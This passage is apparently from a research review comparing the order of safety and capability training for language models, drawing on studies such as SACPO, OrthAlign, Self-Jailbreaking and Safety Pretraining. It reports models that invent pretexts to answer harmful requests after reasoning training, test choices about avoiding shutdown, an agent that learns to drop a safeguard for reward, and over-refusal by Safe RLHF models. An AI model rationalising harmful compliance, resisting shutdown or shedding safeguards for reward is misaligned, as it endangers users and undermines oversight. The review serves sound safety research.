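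Huang and colleagues didn't train a model on safety before reasoning, but the first two rows of their table give some idea of what might happen. Qwen-32B-Instruct already refused most harmful requests, and reasoning training more than tripled its share of harmful answers. In this experiment, each stage damaged what the model had learned before it, which is as much a reason for caution about putting safety first as about putting it last.

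### When the order shouldn't matter

*Safety Tax* used ordinary fine-tuning, which has no specific mechanism for preserving earlier behaviour. RLHF normally penalises moving away from the starting model, which can in theory make the order of safety and capability training irrelevant.

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual objective is

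$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, add a safety score $g(x,y)$ whose average must reach a set level. With the right Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the best policy satisfies

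$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\lambda g(x,y)/\beta}$$

A developer can therefore apply one factor in each round of training, and multiplication gives the same result in either order. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a detailed answer or a cautious one. If helpfulness training multiplies the odds of the detailed answer by 4, and safety training multiplies the odds of the cautious answer by 8, the cautious answer ends up twice as likely, whichever round comes first.

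This works only if each round reaches its exact optimum and the penalty in the second round keeps the model close to the result of the first round rather than to the original model. That penalty preserves the earlier training. The proof also depends on how the penalty measures distance.

The paper's method, SACPO, uses simpler algorithms than RLHF for each round. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Wachi and colleagues applied them to Alpaca-7B, an assistant with 7 billion parameters, using a dataset with more than 30,000 expert comparisons. GPT-4 judged the results for helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and for safety on 83 risky prompts.

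With DPO in both rounds, the two orders mostly produced comparable models, as the theory predicts. A noticeable gap appeared at one setting of the penalty when safety came first, and Wachi and colleagues have no definite explanation for it. The comparison also isn't exact, because they used $\beta = 0.1$ in the first round for helpfulness but 0.01 for safety. The choice of algorithm could matter more than the order. Training for helpfulness with DPO and then for safety with KTO gave much worse results than using DPO in both rounds.

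*OrthAlign* (2025) tests the order with a method that restricts the second round of training to weight changes that should have little effect on what the model learned in the first. The table gives the results for a Llama 3 model. The helpfulness column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
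| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety first, then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| Helpfulness first, then safety | 92.7% | 61.9% |

*OrthAlign* concludes that its method is robust to the order of training because the average of the two scores is 79.6% with safety first and 77.3% with safety last. However, each objective scored higher when trained last, and the model trained on safety first gave about 60% more harmful answers than the one trained on safety last (11.9% against 7.3%). How much this difference matters depends on how many harmful requests the model receives.

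### Learning both at once

Safe RLHF, an earlier method that Wachi and colleagues use as their main comparison, trains for helpfulness and safety together. It learns one model of what people find helpful and another of what they find safe. It then maximises the helpfulness score, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training to keep the average safety score above a limit. This is the constrained approach from robot control, with learned models in place of the simulator's reward and cost.

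Wachi and colleagues object that joint training is complex and unstable, and that Safe RLHF often produces models that refuse too much. They add that a multiplier is hard to adjust when measurements of a language model's safety are noisy. SACPO instead trains models with several fixed penalty settings, or averages the weights of a model trained only for helpfulness with those of the same model after very strong safety training.

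Most versions of SACPO were more helpful and safer than Safe RLHF, even though later versions of Safe RLHF had more and better data. This favours SACPO as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training in steps. Safe RLHF uses PPO and SACPO uses DPO or KTO, so the difference could come from the algorithms.

### How later training weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning an assistant can weaken its refusals even if the new examples are harmless and unrelated to safety. A common explanation is catastrophic forgetting, and *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) gives it some support. Fine-tuning on maths made models more willing to follow malicious requests, and the neurons most important for safety changed disproportionately.

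However, forgetting can't be the whole explanation. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models on 313 clearly harmful requests before and after harmless reasoning training. Fewer than 5% of the requests led to a harmful answer before the training, and 60 to 95% did afterwards. Yet when asked, the reasoning models still classified 95 to 99% of the same requests as unsafe, so they could still recognise harm but no longer acted on it consistently.

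In 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, the chain of thought contained a justification for complying, for example an assumption, made without evidence, that someone asking about a crime was a security professional. Yong and Bach tested whether this reasoning caused the change by regenerating individual sentences until they no longer contained such a justification. The original sentences shifted the network's internal activity towards compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the replacements had almost no effect.

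Some of the affected models had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. This seems to conflict with *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers left average harmfulness about the same. Across its models and five safety benchmarks, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 after supervised fine-tuning.

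The average makes reinforcement learning look somewhat safer than it was for models that already had safety training. It includes models that had never been trained as assistants and had little safety to lose, such as a maths model whose share of harmful answers on the largest benchmark fell from 62.6% to 38.0%. These are the results on the same benchmark, with 1,000 prompts, for models that started as assistants:

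| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning on maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

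With this many prompts, the rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is unlikely to be due to chance, although the same model changed little on the four smaller benchmarks. Reinforcement learning still did far less damage than fine-tuning, but the training data also differed, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for reinforcement learning to preserve safety. It multiplies the probability of each kind of response by $w = e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is now the chance that the response solves the task. If $s$ is the chance that the response is safe, the average safety changes by

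$$\frac{\text{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

Average safety stays the same if success and safety are unrelated, and falls if successful responses tend to be less safe. For example, if two kinds of response are equally common, one 70% safe and the other 90% safe, average safety is 80%. If training then makes the less safe kind three times as common as the other, the average falls to 75%.

The theorem describes the best policy for each prompt separately. In practice, training on maths prompts changes weights that the model also uses for harmful requests, so its answers to those requests can change even though no reward depended on them. The worst-case bound doesn't rule this out either. If training concentrates all the probability on a tenth of the original responses, the bound allows safety to change by up to 3, but safety is a probability and can't change by more than 1 anyway.

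The two studies also used different models, prompts and scoring rules, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can preserve safety but doesn't do so reliably. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a broader comparison of 32 models, concludes that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. It also ranks three reasoning models as the safest, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning itself makes a model unsafe.

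Yong and Bach's remedy was to train for safety and reasoning together. They retrained a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, starting again from the original assistant model and adding only 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples. The new model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests and reasoned as well as the earlier version. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse for complying before the refusal.

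### Moving safety to the start

Another response is to teach safety so early that later training has trouble removing it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness and had another model rewrite much of the harmful material with context and warnings. They turned the worst of it into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into lessons about why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a special tag throughout harmful passages so that the model would learn to tell them apart from safe text.

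All the models then had ordinary safety fine-tuning, after which almost none of the harmful requests succeeded, whatever the pre-training. The difference appeared only after a further round of fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Pre-training data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
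| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harm tags | about 8% |

A test immediately after safety fine-tuning would not have shown any of this. Removing harmful text made the model more vulnerable, which Maini and colleagues attribute to its never having learned how to respond to such material. Early learning may not be the only cause of the result in the last row, because the tags can also be used to steer the model while it writes. At each step, a search procedure can discard the half of the candidate continuations that are most likely, by the model's estimate, to lead to a tag.

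Introducing the tags only during fine-tuning gave a success rate of about 30%. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that safety has to be part of pre-training. But the comparison model had standard pre-training, so some of the difference may come from its lack of rewritten text, refusals and lessons. The general result has the same limitation, because safety pre-training adds a great deal of safety data as well as moving it earlier. The experiments also cover only one small model size and one kind of later training.

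In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a lasting effect in larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. They used synthetic stories, articles and other documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for about 1% of the pre-training data. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable and an unacceptable action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The model trained with these documents chose the unacceptable action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary data. On questions for which they had written no documents, the rates were 6% and 40%.

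After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the shares were 9% and 34%. So early training made a difference that later safety training didn't remove. But random answers to a two-option question would be unacceptable half the time, so the 45% may partly reflect guessing. Choosing the right option in a test is also much easier than behaving well over a long task.

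Adding the documents only in the last 10% of pre-training gave most of the benefit, so the model doesn't need to learn about safety before it learns anything else. Early exposure to bad examples also didn't do lasting harm in this test. After the later training, a model that had read extra documents about misbehaving AI systems made fewer unacceptable choices than the model trained on ordinary data.

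### Orders in published training methods

Published methods differ in the order they use. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason first, then used another round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and harmless. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which fine-tuning brings out the model's capabilities and reinforcement learning then targets safety and answer quality. Safety training can also have its own stages. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) describes the usual procedure as fine-tuning on safe examples, then reinforcement learning with a reward for safe answers.

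*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends teaching safety before training on the main task. In its example, an agent that acts on websites for its users first imitates good demonstrations, then learns preferences about taste and safety, and only then trains on task reward. According to the guide, the agent would otherwise learn during reinforcement learning to drop a safeguard for a slightly higher completion rate.

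This concern is reasonable, but the proposed order doesn't resolve it, because the agent can still unlearn a rule in the final stage. That stage needs its own safeguard, such as a penalty for deviating from the earlier policy, a separate reward for safety, or safety examples mixed into the task data.

### How far the robot results carry over

Robot experiments can suggest what to test in language models, but they are not evidence of how language models behave. The risk of forgetting discussed in LexiSafe resembles the loss of refusals after fine-tuning. But Yong and Bach's models could still recognise harmful requests, so preserving only a network's ability to recognise danger might not be enough.

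Many of the robot methods keep a filter or recovery policy in place, so they don't rely on the task policy to retain safe behavior. The closest equivalent for a language model is a separate classifier that checks requests and answers. Training the language model further wouldn't change the classifier's weights, although it could change the kinds of answers the classifier has to judge. Oh and colleagues' separation theorem doesn't cover this arrangement in practice, because it requires a filter that never makes a mistake, and people disagree about which answers are harmful.

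There is also less reason to expect safety to speed up learning in language models than in robots. A robot that avoids falling gets more practice at walking, but a language model doesn't get better at maths by refusing to help with a crime. *Safety Tax*, SACPO and *OrthAlign* compare only finished models, so they provide no evidence about learning speed.

To test the effect of order directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same safety and reasoning examples, with the safety examples first, last or mixed in. They would then fine-tune every copy on the same harmless data and measure safety and reasoning again. Huang and colleagues' experiment is close to the version with safety last, and Yong and Bach's is close to the mixed version, but the two experiments used models of different sizes and different safety examples.
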